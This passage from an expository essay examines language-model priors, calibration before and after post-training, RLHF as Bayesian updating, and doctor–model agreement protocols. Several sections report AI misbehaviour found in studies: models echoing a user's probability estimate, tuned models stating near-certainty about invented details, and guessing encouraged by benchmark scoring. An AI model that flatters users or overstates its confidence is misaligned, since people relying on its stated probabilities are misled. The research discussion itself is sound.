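| Sparse and strong | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.79 | 0.68 |
| Recovered from GPT-4 | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.86 | 0.79 |

The errors are on a scale from 0 to 1, so even the best prior's predictions were typically off by about 19 percentage points. Some error is unavoidable, because the method assumes that GPT-4 answers with random draws, while the predictions were averages. But the recovered prior's error was only 0.02 lower than the uniform prior's in the generative case, and it was 0.01 higher in the preventive case. The recovered prior's correlation was clearly higher only in the preventive case. This is weak evidence that the chains found a prior GPT-4 uses.

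The other tasks included six everyday quantities, such as cake baking times and films' total earnings. The most common answers from GPT-4 and from people were about the same for all six, though the distributions sometimes had different shapes. GPT-4 and people differed most on the lengths of pharaohs' reigns, which people overestimate because they apply modern lifespans to ancient Egypt. GPT-4's answers were more accurate, presumably because it had learned from more text about ancient Egypt than the participants had read. GPT-4 and people might still share a prior in Aumann's sense, since a difference in information could explain the gap.

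### A prior for coins that may not be one

For coins, GPT-4 was given the number of heads in ten flips and predicted the number in 100. A program then simulated ten flips of a coin with the predicted chance of heads. As this repeated, the predictions drifted towards the extremes until most were close to 0 or 100. If they reflect GPT-4's prior, that prior puts nearly all its weight on coins that keep landing on the same side, which is much stranger than the open-weight models' preference for heads.

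Zhu and Griffiths say that this matches human priors, but their human evidence came from two sources that weren't about coins: how often English texts use phrases for different probabilities, and chains in which people estimated how often each of two words named an object.

*Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?* (Cui and Yu, 2025) shows that a simple rule would produce the same pattern. Suppose the model repeats the share of heads it has seen, so that 7 in 10 becomes 70 in 100. Eventually, ten simulated flips all land on the same side, and from then on the answer is always 0 or always 100. The average share of heads doesn't change, so if the chains start from three heads in ten, 30% of them end at all heads and 70% at all tails. They drift toward these extremes fairly quickly. If θ is the predicted chance of heads, the expected value of θ(1 − θ), which is zero at both extremes, falls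 by a tenth at each step, or 72% over twelve steps.

A Bayesian with a uniform prior would follow this rule if she always reported the most probable value of θ. The researcher would then infer a prior concentrated at 0 and 1, even though hers was uniform.

A Gibbs sampler ends in the same distribution wherever it starts, so Cui and Yu tested the models by varying the number of heads in the first prompt. GPT-4o mini's final answers depended on the start, as the simple rule predicts. GPT-4o nearly always ended at all heads because it avoided predicting zero. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku passed the test, with answers that formed a bell shape around 0.5. So the tested models that behaved most like Bayesian samplers had a sensible prior for coins, and the extreme answers came mainly from models that seemed not to be sampling.

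Cui and Yu didn't test the original GPT-4, so nobody knows which explanation applies to it. The human chains are uncertain in the same way, since people may also repeat the proportion they have just seen. GPT-4 and the participants could have produced similar curves because they share this habit, even if their priors differ.

All the models passed the same test on lifespans, but this doesn't prove they have a prior, because the learner that always answers "80" would pass too. Choi, Gouk and Whitammer (2026), in *Structured Inference with Large Language Gibbs*, explain that if every answer has some chance of coming up at each step, a chain of this kind settles on a single distribution even when no joint distribution could have produced the model's answers. They call the result a compromise among those answers, and it can be useful. When they had Llama 3.1 8B judge solutions to maths problems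 in groups and repeatedly reconsider each judgment in light of the others, its accuracy was 89%, compared with 79% when it judged them once in random order. But language models often fail tests of coherence, so a settled chain may be averaging contradictory answers.

### Asking for the prior directly

*AutoElicit* (Capstick, Krishnan and Barnaghi, 2025) compared the prior a language model gives when asked with the one it seems to use. The researchers asked GPT-3.5-turbo and other language models about linear models, which multiply each of a patient's measurements by a weight and add up the results. For each weight, the language model gave a best guess and a standard deviation. The researchers repeated this with 100 wordings of the task and mixed the answers into one prior.

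They then gave GPT-3.5-turbo invented patients and asked it to make predictions as a linear model would. They estimated the prior it used in context by finding the weights that best reproduced these predictions. They compared the two priors with an energy statistic, which is 0 for identical distributions and can't exceed 1. The statistic ranged from 0.15 for an underactive thyroid to 0.39 for urinary infections. The weights used in context were often close to zero, as if the measurements hardly mattered. On the medical tasks, GPT-3.5-turbo closely followed the instruction to predict linearly, so errors in fitting the weights probably don't explain the difference.

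Capstick and colleagues suspect that GPT-3.5-turbo has the relevant knowledge but can't apply it when it makes predictions. The priors it stated were informative. In a study of people with dementia, a conventional statistical model that started from these priors became accurate at predicting urinary infections over six months earlier in the data collection than one that started from an uninformative prior. A developer should therefore look at the stated prior to find out what GPT-3.5-turbo has learned about infections, but she can't use it to predict what GPT-3.5-turbo will say about her patients.

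Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026), in *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models by Inferring Prior Distributions*, treat the prior as an unknown to solve for, and don't assume that the model is really Bayesian. For each prompt i, they read the model's log-odds between the possible answers, yᵢ, and suppose that

yᵢ = u + δᵢ + noise,

where u is the prior in log-odds and δᵢ is the evidence in the prompt. This is Bayes' rule in log-odds form with some noise added. They looked for the u that best explained all the answers.

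The prompts in the experiments contained no evidence, so δᵢ was zero and the solution for u is the average of the yᵢ, pulled very slightly towards zero. Recovering the prior therefore amounts to averaging the model's answers, and the harder problem of separating a prior from evidence remains untested. The average can also hide large differences between prompts. If a model gives an answer a probability of 80% on half the prompts and 20% on the other half, the method returns 50%, with a small margin of error if there are enough prompts.

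The averages still differed between models. In one set of prompts, models had to say how many places a cipher had shifted each letter, but the text was a random string, so all 26 shifts were equally plausible. Gemma 3 4B strongly favoured one small shift, perhaps because the classical Caesar cipher moves each letter by three places, while Llama 3.2 3B spread its probability more widely. On questions that invited social stereotypes without giving enough information to answer, some models had similar bias scores but different priors. One model might usually answer "unknown" but lean towards the stereotype when it didn't, while another might seldom answer "unknown". Cheng and colleagues didn't compare any of these priors with people's.

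### Newer models and the spread of human answers

GPT-4 is now an old model, and nobody seems to have published a comparison of this kind between people and the leading models of late 2026. In the closest study, *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, Vitali and Banaji (2026) gave GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet a task that psychologists had earlier given to people. In the task, a man and a woman work at a hospital, one as a doctor and the other as a nurse. The models gave the probability that the man was the doctor, learned that one of the two had performed surgery, and gave a new probability. They also estimated what share of doctors and of nurses perform surgery.

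Both models and the 294 people came close to what Bayes' rule implied from their own numbers. But in at least 99% of sessions, the models put the share of nurses who perform surgery at exactly 0%. If that is right, whoever operated must be the doctor, whatever the prior. When Claude gave these shares first, it put the probability that whoever operated was the doctor at 100% in all 210 sessions. When it gave them last, its median answer was 95%, which contradicts the 0% that followed. The order affected people's answers too, but less.

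Models also vary less than people do. *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences* (2026) compares models' whole distributions of probability judgments with people's. Raising the temperature made the models' answers more varied and brought some models closer to people, but giving them different personas didn't reproduce the variation among people.

The proof behind iterated learning assumes that all the learners in a chain have the same prior. If half of them expect short poems and half expect long ones, the researcher may recover a broad "human prior" that none of them holds. GPT-4's prior could closely match that distribution and still differ from every participant's. An individual developer's prior may also be far from the average.

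### When will superhuman AI arrive?

No one took part in these studies as a developer of GPT-4. The nearest available substitute is surveys of AI researchers, which can be compared with one of Zhu and Griffiths's chains. When they asked GPT-4 directly when superhuman AI would arrive, its responses were mostly apologies and vague ranges. In the chain, they instead asked when AI might surpass human capabilities in all areas if it reaches human-level intelligence by year T. A program then picked the next T at random from the years between 2024 and GPT-4's answer, with each year equally likely. The answers settled after about five steps, with a median of 2042.

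Since 2016, the research group AI Impacts has surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI venues. Korzekwa and colleagues describe its 2023 survey, in which 2,778 researchers together gave a 50% chance that unaided machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the 2024 survey. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the date for a 50% chance in that survey was 2042, the same year as GPT-4's median.

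GPT-4's agreement with the researchers could easily be luck, because GPT-4 answered a different question and the researchers' own answers can change greatly with wording. When the 2024 survey asked them when machines could automate every occupation, their date was 2098, 56 years later than their answer to a similar-sounding question.

The design of the chain may also have produced much of the result. Suppose GPT-4 added ten years to the date in each prompt. If one answer is x years after 2024, the next prompt's date, T, is on average x/2 years after 2024, so the next answer averages x/2 + 10. Wherever the chain begins, the average answer settles at x = 20, or 2044, and the median at about 2043. The result would then depend on how long GPT-4 expects the step from human-level to superhuman AI to take, and on the researchers' choice of 2024 as the earliest year. An earliest year of 2030 would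 have moved the median six years later. Zhu and Griffiths's median doesn't rule out this explanation.

Even if 2042 were GPT-4's median estimate, it would be a posterior, formed after training on text that may well have included news of earlier surveys and other people's forecasts. Its estimate would then match researchers' estimates partly because it had learned what they said.

The researchers' date is also a posterior. Portfolio gives the dates from earlier surveys as 2061 (in 2016), 2059 (in 2022) and 2047 (in 2023). Different people answered each time, but much better AI systems probably explain more of the large shift after 2022 than the change in respondents does. By the end of 2024, the respondents had seen systems that came out after GPT-4's training, and some knew of unpublished experiments. Different priors and different evidence can lead to the same answer, as with the urns.

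The respondents also don't represent GPT-4's developers well. Only about 10% of those invited replied, and Portfolio reports that staff of the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the venues AI Impacts used to compile its list. A single date also doesn't show how much researchers disagree. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports an October 2026 poll of 103 AI researchers in which 22% said that artificial general intelligence already exists and 4% said that it can't be built.

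A fairer comparison would give GPT-4 and the developer the same evidence. A researcher could summarise the last few years in GPT-4's prompt and ask again. If GPT-4's date then matched the developer's, a difference in information would be a good explanation for the original gap. If a gap remained, the cause could be a different prior, a failure to update properly, or something the developer knew that the summary left out.

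## Stated probabilities before and after post-training

A chat model's stated probability depends partly on the post-training that made it an assistant. In 2023, OpenAI published a comparison of GPT-4 before and after this stage. It compared the probabilities GPT-4 gave to the options in multiple-choice questions with how often those options were right. The probabilities matched the frequencies well before reinforcement learning and much less well afterwards.

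*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reprints the charts and explains why the match is good before post-training. Suppose a pretrained model gives about 80% to a large group of answers that are right only 70% of the time. Lowering the probabilities of the whole group would reduce the model's loss, so the error shouldn't remain once training is complete. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) found that this kind of calibration extends to the meanings of answers as well as their exact words. Even pretrained models with under a billion weights had it, but they were underconfident on maths problems when they reasoned step by step.

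### Calibration in newer models

Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, repeated the comparison on six open models from 2024 and 2025, using multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects. They measured the expected calibration error. To calculate it, they sorted the probabilities into ten bands, found the gap in each band between the average probability and the share of answers that were right, and averaged the gaps, weighting each by the number of answers in its band. If a model gives every answer a probability of 0.9 and 70% of them are right, its error is 0.2.

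They tested each instruction-tuned model twice, once with plain text and once in the chat format that ordinary users see.

| Model | Pretrained | Tuned, plain text | Tuned, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.25 |

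The average error rose from 0.06 to 0.22, while average accuracy rose from 68% to 73%. Most of the increase in error came from the tuning rather than the chat format.

These figures come from token probabilities. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also proposed each of the four options in turn as the answer and asked the models for the percentage chance that it was right. On this test, the pretrained models' average error was 0.39, and the tuned models' was 0.61 in the chat format. A model that answered "100%" for every option would get 0.75, because a quarter of the options are right. Earlier work that the researchers cite found that tuned models' stated percentages were better calibrated than their token probabilities. The results may differ because three-quarters of the answers the models judged in this test were wrong.

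The models' stated confidence in an answer was also 18 percentage points higher on average when the answer appeared as their own earlier reply than when it appeared in the user's message. Authorship could be evidence that an answer is correct if a model is right more often than its users, but in this experiment the researchers supplied the answers in both cases. A developer will therefore usually get a better-calibrated opinion of an answer from a model if she presents the answer as her own.

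*The Alignment Paradox* (2026) reports a similar decline on 22,267 factual questions. The error of Llama 3.1 8B rose from 0.018 to 0.262 after post-training. The pretrained models made confident mistakes on at most 0.5% of the questions, while the post-trained ones gave probabilities of 95% or more to invented details about little-known subjects.

Post-training may not have destroyed the better-calibrated signal. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found a pattern of internal activity in pretrained models that correlates with confidence. Adding this pattern to the activity of the tuned versions changed their stated confidence in all three model families tested. The paper suggests that a tuned model may still carry the signal but fail to use it when it states a number.

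Evidence on the leading closed models is thinner, partly because outsiders usually can't test the pretrained versions. *Honesty & Hallucinations* reports that Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview (a report on the model's abilities and risks) counts calibration as part of honesty, and that the model did better than earlier Claude models on nearly every honesty measure. That is encouraging, but a model can become more honest overall without becoming better calibrated.

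### How a reward acts like evidence

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers first train a reward model, a network that predicts which of two texts a person would prefer. They then train the language model to write texts that get a high reward. If they did only this, the best possible language model would always write the single text with the highest reward. So they usually add a penalty for moving away from the original model.

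Let π₀(x) be the probability that the original model writes the text x, and let r(x) be the reward for x. Training looks for the probabilities π that maximise

E_π[r(x)] − β KL(π ‖ π₀),

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence and β sets the strength of the penalty. Now define

π\*(x) = π₀(x) exp(r(x)/β) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to one. If we write out the divergence and collect the terms, the objective becomes

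β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π\*).

Z doesn't depend on π, and a divergence has its minimum, zero, when its two arguments are the same. The best π is therefore π\*. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) includes a version of this proof.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that π\* has the form of a posterior, with the original model π₀ as the prior and exp(r/β) in place of the likelihood. Suppose the original model gives one answer a probability of 0.6 and the only alternative 0.4, the first answer's reward is higher by 1, and β is 0.5. The odds of the first answer start at 1.5 to 1. Training multiplies them by exp(1/0.5), or about 7.4, which makes them about 11 to 1 and raises the answer's probability to about 0.92.

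The calculation is the same whether or not the first answer is true. If the raters preferred the second answer by the same margin, its probability would rise from 0.4 to 0.83. In Korbak and colleagues' account, the "evidence" is that the text is good by the standard of the reward, which is not the same as the text being correct.

Even if the raters track the truth, the update may be the wrong size. Suppose they pick the right answer 70% of the time. A Bayesian who learned that they had picked the first answer would multiply its odds by 7/3 and give it a probability of 0.78. Training would give the same result only if β were about 1.2. The method doesn't require developers to set β according to the raters' reliability, and Korbak and colleagues accept that their account gives little guidance on such settings.

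*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes that a strong penalty produces a modest update. With β at 2, the first answer's probability would rise only to 0.71. But the paper also notes that an explicit penalty often makes little difference in practice compared with stopping training once the model has moved a certain distance. The formula is best read as the target of training, which a real run may not reach.

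A model can become overconfident without getting worse at answering. For example, a pretrained model might give its top answer a probability of 0.6 on each of many questions and be right on 60% of them. If raters can't check the facts and consistently prefer the more typical-sounding answer, and that is the model's top answer, training would raise all these probabilities to 0.92. The model would still be right 60% of the time.

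A stated probability is also text that can earn a reward. If the original model writes "60% sure" with probability 0.7 and "90% sure" with probability 0.3, and the higher number has a reward advantage of 1, the trained model will write "90% sure" about three times in four, without any new information about the question. This is a practical concern because Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite research in which reward models often favoured confident responses whether or not they were correct.

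*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes another effect, in which models trained on human feedback adjust their confidence to agree with the user. If a developer mentions that she thinks a bill has a 30% chance of passing and the system then answers "about 30%", it may be repeating her estimate. To get an estimate unaffected by her opinion, she has to ask before stating it.

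### Do raters pass on the developers' beliefs?

Developers influence the reward by writing the guidelines, hiring the raters and deciding which texts to compare. Kalai and colleagues mention that post-training makes models less likely to repeat common misconceptions and conspiracy theories, and on those subjects the models presumably moved closer to their developers' beliefs.

However, raters aren't the developers. Korbak and colleagues collected agreement rates from earlier projects of this kind. Raters made the same choice as the researchers in 77% of comparisons in one project and 63% in another. Random choices would agree 50% of the time, so in the second project a rater's choice was fairly weak evidence of what the researchers would have preferred. Raters agreed with one another in 68% and 72% of comparisons.

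Raters also compare texts that may differ in tone, length and helpfulness. A rater who has never heard of a bill can still prefer one forecast of its chances to another because it gives clearer reasons. Training on this preference then changes the model's future forecasts, even though neither the rater nor the developer had any belief about the bill.

In principle, a developer could use rewards to install her own prior. Suppose the reward favours "the bill will pass" by the same amount, r, whatever the prompt says about the bill. Training then adds a constant, r/β, to the model's log-odds, which changes its prior for the bill but not how it responds to evidence. To bring a system from 0.70 down to a developer's 0.50 with β at 0.5, the reward for "pass" would have to be 0.42 lower than the reward for "fail". But she would need to know both priors, and she would have to repeat the calculation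 for every other question. Ordinary raters don't attempt this, so I see little reason to expect post-training to give a model its developers' prior outside the subjects that the guidelines cover.

### Tests that reward guessing

Developers also train and select models for their scores on standard tests. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates. They blame such errors on the way tests are scored. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 20% chance of being right averages 0.2 points by guessing and zero by admitting ignorance, so it scores better if it always guesses. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined were scored this way.

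They propose stating a confidence target, t, in the instructions and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. With a target of 0.75, a mistake costs 3 points. A model with probability p of being right then expects

p − 3(1 − p) = 4p − 3

points from answering, which is above zero only if p is more than 0.75.

The usual marking ignores any percentage a model states, so it doesn't directly reward a false one. A model could guess, add that it is only 20% sure, and get the same mark as one that gave the same answer and claimed to be certain. For the same reason, the marking doesn't keep the percentage accurate. The proposed targets would improve the decision about when to answer, but a model could meet them without ever stating a number.

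### Paying for accurate confidence

A scoring rule grades the number itself. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability, q, and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If a forecaster's own probability is p, she expects a score of

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

Her choice of q doesn't affect the last term, and the first term is smallest when q = p, so she does best by reporting her own probability, as she would under any proper scoring rule.

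Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, used the Brier score to train a language model that writes an answer and then states its confidence in that answer. The reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the Brier score of the confidence. If an answer has probability p of being right and the model reports p as its confidence, the average reward is p − p(1 − p) = p². This grows with p, so the model does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

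The point for correctness is necessary because, with the Brier score alone, a model could get a perfect score by giving an absurd answer and stating a confidence of zero. The scoring rule also matters. If the logarithm of the probability given to the outcome replaced the Brier term, an honest answer with a 50% chance of being right would score 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, less than the zero that the absurd answer would score.

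The team started from the pretrained Qwen2.5-7B and trained it on 20,000 questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions so the model would often lack the information it needed. They compared their method with ordinary training that rewards only correct answers, then tested both on six other sets of questions.

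| | Accuracy, trained task | Calibration error, trained task | Accuracy, other tasks | Calibration error, other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness and Brier reward | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The pretrained model did badly here because the test used its stated confidence rather than its token probabilities. After ordinary training, the error on both kinds of task almost exactly matched the share of wrong answers, as we'd expect if the model stated a confidence near 100% every time. Its confidence was also no better than chance at separating right from wrong answers.

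The Brier reward nearly removed the error on the trained task and lowered accuracy by about one percentage point. On other tasks the error was still large, at 0.21. A separate network that Damani and colleagues trained to predict whether answers were right did nearly as well, with errors of 0.07 on the trained task and 0.24 on the others, but it requires running two large models. The Brier reward also made the model's confidence more coherent. Its confidences in rival answers to the same question added up to about 1 on the trained task, though they still tended to exceed 1 on unfamiliar tasks.

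Merely asking the model with ordinary training for an analysis of uncertainty helped much less, reducing its error on the trained task only from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained with the Brier reward had an error of 0.09 even without writing the analysis.

These runs had no penalty for moving away from the original model, so the formula for π\* doesn't describe them. Without a penalty, training pushes the model towards whichever number gets the highest average reward. This does no harm when the reward is a Brier score, because that number is then the probability of being right.

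The Brier reward trains the model towards the answer key, and the developer's beliefs affect the reward only where she wrote the key or chose the questions. If she replaced the outcome in the formula with her own probability, the model would get the highest reward by copying that probability. Their reports would then match on the training questions, but she couldn't infer from this how the model would respond to new evidence.

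### Two calibrated forecasters

A developer could have fixed the calibration of the ordinarily trained model without further training. The model was right 63% of the time on the trained task, so she could have replaced every stated confidence with 63%. The calibration error would have fallen to zero, and the Brier score would have fallen from 0.37 to 0.23 (0.63 × 0.37), close to the 0.21 that Damani and colleagues achieved. But the new numbers wouldn't help anyone decide which answers to trust, because they would all be the same. Likewise, a model that gave 25% to every option in a four-way test would be perfectly calibrated on the measure that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues used.

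Suppose a developer and a system forecast the same thousand bills, of which 500 pass. The developer gives every bill a probability of 0.5. The system gives 0.9 to 500 bills, of which 450 pass, and 0.1 to the other 500, of which 50 pass. Both are perfectly calibrated, but they give different probabilities for every bill.

The developer's Brier score is 0.25 and the system's is 0.09. *are language models good at making predictions* splits this score into parts, including calibration and resolution. Resolution measures how far the pass rate in each group of forecasts is from the overall pass rate. The developer's forecasts form only one group, so her resolution is zero. The pass rate in each of the system's groups is 0.4 away from the overall rate of 0.5, so its resolution is 0.4², or 0.16, which accounts for the whole difference between the two scores.

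As with the radar, the system and its developer may share a prior and differ only in their information. For example, both might think that half of all bills pass, and that a bill passes with probability 0.9 if a committee has backed it and 0.1 if not, but only the system has read the committee votes. When the developer hears that the system gives a bill 0.9, she moves to 0.9 as well.

But the same forecasts could come from different priors. Perhaps the AI system and its developer have both read the committee votes, but the votes are irrelevant under the developer's prior. She then learns nothing from hearing the system's forecast of 0.9, so she stays at 0.5.

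The forecasts and outcomes are the same in both stories, so a calibration test cannot distinguish them. A shared prior also doesn't guarantee calibration. A developer and a system with the same prior and evidence might both give all thousand bills a probability of 0.8 and both be miscalibrated.

If the system's forecasts prove accurate, the developer who dismissed the committee votes should still start to trust its probabilities, as long as her prior gave some chance that the votes mattered.

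## A doctor and a predictive model exchanging estimates

A record of past outcomes can also lead two forecasters to agree when they don't know whether they share a prior. *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2024) starts with a medical example. A predictive model has learned from far more patients than a doctor will see, but the doctor notices things that are hard to enter into a computer, such as how a patient reacts to touch. The model estimates the probability that the patient has a disease, the doctor replies with her own estimate, the model revises, and they continue until two successive estimates differ by less than a tolerance, ε. Then both learn whether the patient had the disease, and they repeat the process with the next patient.

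The doctor didn't build the model, but nothing in the mathematics would change if one of its developers took her place.

### How long would two Bayesians have to talk?

If the doctor and the model were Bayesians with a common prior, Aumann's theorem would rule out a lasting disagreement, but reaching agreement might take too long to be useful. Aaronson, in *The Complexity of Agreement*, at first suspected that this was why honest, rational people go on disagreeing. He found that it wasn't. Two Bayesians who take turns announcing their estimates will come within ε of each other, with probability at least 1 − δ, after a number of messages on the order of

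1/(δε²).

"On the order of" means the formula leaves out a constant factor. The bound doesn't depend on how much the two know, and it still holds if each message is a two-bit summary instead of an exact number.

This is again because a Bayesian can't predict which way the other's reply will differ from her own estimate. The announcements therefore form a random walk with no drift, and while the two disagree, each step is longer than ε. After k steps, such a walk has typically moved about ε√k, so it can't stay between 0 and 1 for many more than 1/ε² steps.

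The result concerns only whether the agents agree with each other. Two agents who ignored their evidence and both said 50% would agree at once. Aaronson concluded that the length of the conversation isn't a major barrier to agreement. That leaves differences between priors to be explained.

### Calibration in place of a common prior

Collina and colleagues require both parties to satisfy a condition they call conversation calibration, and they don't assume any prior. Suppose the model first estimates a 30% chance of illness for each of 1,000 patients. The doctor examines them and replies with 60% for 250 of them and 20% for the other 750. Her replies are conversation-calibrated if 150 patients in each group turn out to be ill. In general, among all cases in which one party has just said v′ and the other answers v, the outcome must happen a fraction v of the time. This must hold in every round,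 whichever party is answering.

Ordinary calibration is a weaker condition. Suppose the model estimates a 30% chance of illness for patients in one group and 80% for those in another, equally large group, and the doctor then says 60% for both. If 40% of the first group and 80% of the second are ill, her 60% is right overall, but she has failed to use the model's estimates.

The condition is weaker than Bayesian rationality, because each party only has to take account of the last number it heard, not the whole conversation. A Bayesian with a correct prior satisfies it in the long run, whatever the other party does. A Bayesian with a wrong prior may not, but the outcomes will show this. In the urn example, the system's report of 2/3 was too high, and a system that kept records would learn to lower it. Both parties' numbers must match the same list of outcomes, which takes the place of the common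 prior in Aumann's proof.

### Why the disagreement can't last

Take the cases in which one party said v′, the other answered v, and the outcome happened a fraction v of the time. By the same calculation as for the Brier score, the average squared error is

(v′ − v)² + v(1 − v) for the first estimate, and v(1 − v) for the reply.

The reply therefore lowers the average error by (v′ − v)². For the 1,000 patients above, the error falls from 0.21 to 0.18.

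Now suppose that after some round the conversation is still going in more than a fraction δ of all cases. In each of these, the last two estimates were at least ε apart, so the last reply lowered the average error over all cases by at least δε². The average error can't start above 1 or fall below 0, so there can be at most

1/(ε²δ)

such rounds. If ε and δ are both 0.1, the limit is 1,000 rounds, where a round is a single estimate from one side. By then the doctor and the model have come within ten percentage points of each other on at least 90% of patients, and their final estimates are more accurate on average than either party's first ones.

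Exchanging 1,000 estimates about one patient would be impractical, but the limit assumes that every round brings only the smallest possible improvement, 0.001. The doctor's first reply in the example brought an improvement of 0.03. For yes-or-no outcomes, the same argument gives a limit of about 250, because calibrated estimates can't have an average error above 0.25.

In another version, the doctor and the model exchange recommended treatments instead of numbers, and stop when each estimates that the other's recommendation is almost as good as its own. If they measure the benefit of a treatment on a scale from 0 to 1 and accept a loss of ε, they need at most about 1/(εδ) rounds, or 100 in this case. This limit doesn't depend on the number of possible outcomes.

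### How many patients does it take?

These guarantees need many cases whose outcomes both parties learn. Collina and colleagues provide a procedure that makes any model conversation-calibrated in the long run, even if an adversary chooses the patients. If both sides use it, they stay under 2/(ε²δ) rounds once they have seen on the order of 1/(ε⁶δ³) cases. With both tolerances at 0.1, that is a billion cases, and the constants in the proof raise this to trillions. Far fewer would probably be enough if the patients came from a stable population.

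Outcomes must also be known regardless of what the doctor and the model predicted. If a hospital takes biopsies only from patients with high estimates, it never finds out how many of the others had tumours, so nobody can check the low estimates.

The procedure makes little use of the model. The original network provides only the first estimate for each patient. After that, the procedure finds past cases that reached the same round with a similar estimate from the doctor, and predicts from their outcomes without using the patient's scan again. If the doctor says 60%, and only 40% of the past patients for whom she said this were ill, the model's next estimate will be about 40%. If she is already calibrated, the model will roughly repeat her estimate and the conversation will end. Only the doctor combines the scan with the physical examination, when she responds to the model's first estimate.

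The records also don't help with questions that come up only once. They can show whose probabilities for tumours to trust, but there are no past cases of superhuman AI arriving. Collina and colleagues do prove a version for a single conversation, with a limit of 3/(ε²δ) messages, but it requires both parties to be Bayesians who share a correct prior.

### Agreeing without pooling what they know

Suppose a treatment works if a patient has exactly one of two genes and fails otherwise. Half of patients have the first gene, and half have the second, independently of the first. The model's input shows only whether a patient has the first gene, and the doctor knows only whether the patient has the second. Both estimate a 50% chance that the treatment will work, so they agree at once and are perfectly calibrated. Yet with both pieces of information, either could predict every outcome with certainty.

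*Collaborative Prediction* (Collina, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) uses an abstract version of this example to show that two parties can agree without having pooled their information. It then works out when exchanging estimates is enough to pool it. Each party has to do more than match frequencies. When the cases are grouped by the last two estimates, its predictions in every group must be at least as accurate as those of the best rule, from some chosen class, that uses its own information. The model therefore has to keep consulting the scan in later rounds.

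Another condition is that whenever a rule using both parties' information beats a constant guess, some rule using only one party's information must also beat it, if only slightly. The final estimates are then at least as accurate as the best rule that uses everything. Linear rules, which add up weighted features, satisfy this condition, so the doctor and the model can match the best linear rule without sharing their data. With the two genes, however, the best linear rule is to say 50% every time, so the guarantee only ensures that the final estimates are at least as accurate as that constant guess.

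### Two models in a maze

In *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably*, Shi, Hussing and colleagues (2026) tested conversation calibration with models on both sides. Two agents each saw a different half of the squares in a six-by-six maze. They took turns for four rounds, sending either a proposed next move or a probability for each possible move.

Small transformers trained for this task solved more mazes with each round when they exchanged probabilities, but not when they exchanged moves. The researchers then distorted the probabilities by making them overconfident and pulling them towards the previous message, and success fell with each round. A small network, trained on past outcomes to correct each message given the previous one, restored nearly all of the lost success.

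A recommendation can leave out information that a probability would include. In an example from the same paper, Alice's first fact moves the probability that an action is right up or down by 0.20, Bob's fact moves it by 0.15, and Alice's second fact moves it by 0.10. Bob's fact can't reverse Alice's first recommendation, so if they exchange only recommendations, he repeats hers and she never learns what he knows. In a quarter of cases, they end up with a different action from the one the three facts together support. Three numerical messages are enough to pool all three facts.

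General-purpose language models did less well. For GPT-5, GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.4-nano, stating probabilities worked no better than proposing moves, and for GPT-4.1-mini it worked only slightly better. The researchers then trained correcting networks on 100 mazes and tested them on 30 others. After four rounds, all four models solved at least twice as many mazes as they had with uncorrected probabilities.

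Part of this gain comes from the layout of the mazes. Every maze ran from the top left to the bottom right, so the correct move was down or right 97% of the time. Shi and colleagues tried a crude rule that replaced any preference for up or left with an even split between down and right. For GPT-5.4-nano, this worked about as well as the trained correction, which suggests that the correction mainly supplied information missing from the model's prior about mazes. For GPT-5, the trained correction did slightly better than the rule.

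Saying more didn't help GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5.4-nano, which solved almost no mazes when they passed on their full answers instead. GPT-5.4-nano, however, solved more than 85% when it could see the whole maze. Doctors might respond differently to a stream of probabilities, and we can't tell from these experiments whether their replies would be conversation-calibrated.

### Starting from different priors

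Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, asks how long people and AI systems would take to reach agreement if they start from different priors and have no record of outcomes. His agents try to agree on the expected values of one or more functions, such as how harmless an answer is. He measures how far apart they start by their prior distance, which for two agents is the sum, over all states, of the absolute difference between their probabilities. It is zero only if the priors are the same. If one agent gives "mostly red" a probability of 0.5 and the other gives it 0.8, they differ by 0.3 on each kind of urn, so their prior distance is 0.6.

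Nayebi's algorithm has two stages:

1. The agents exchange messages and use them to rule out states. After each round, a subroutine checks whether any single prior could have produced all the agents' current posteriors.
2. Once the subroutine finds such a prior, the agents adopt it and continue with Aaronson's method until they agree.

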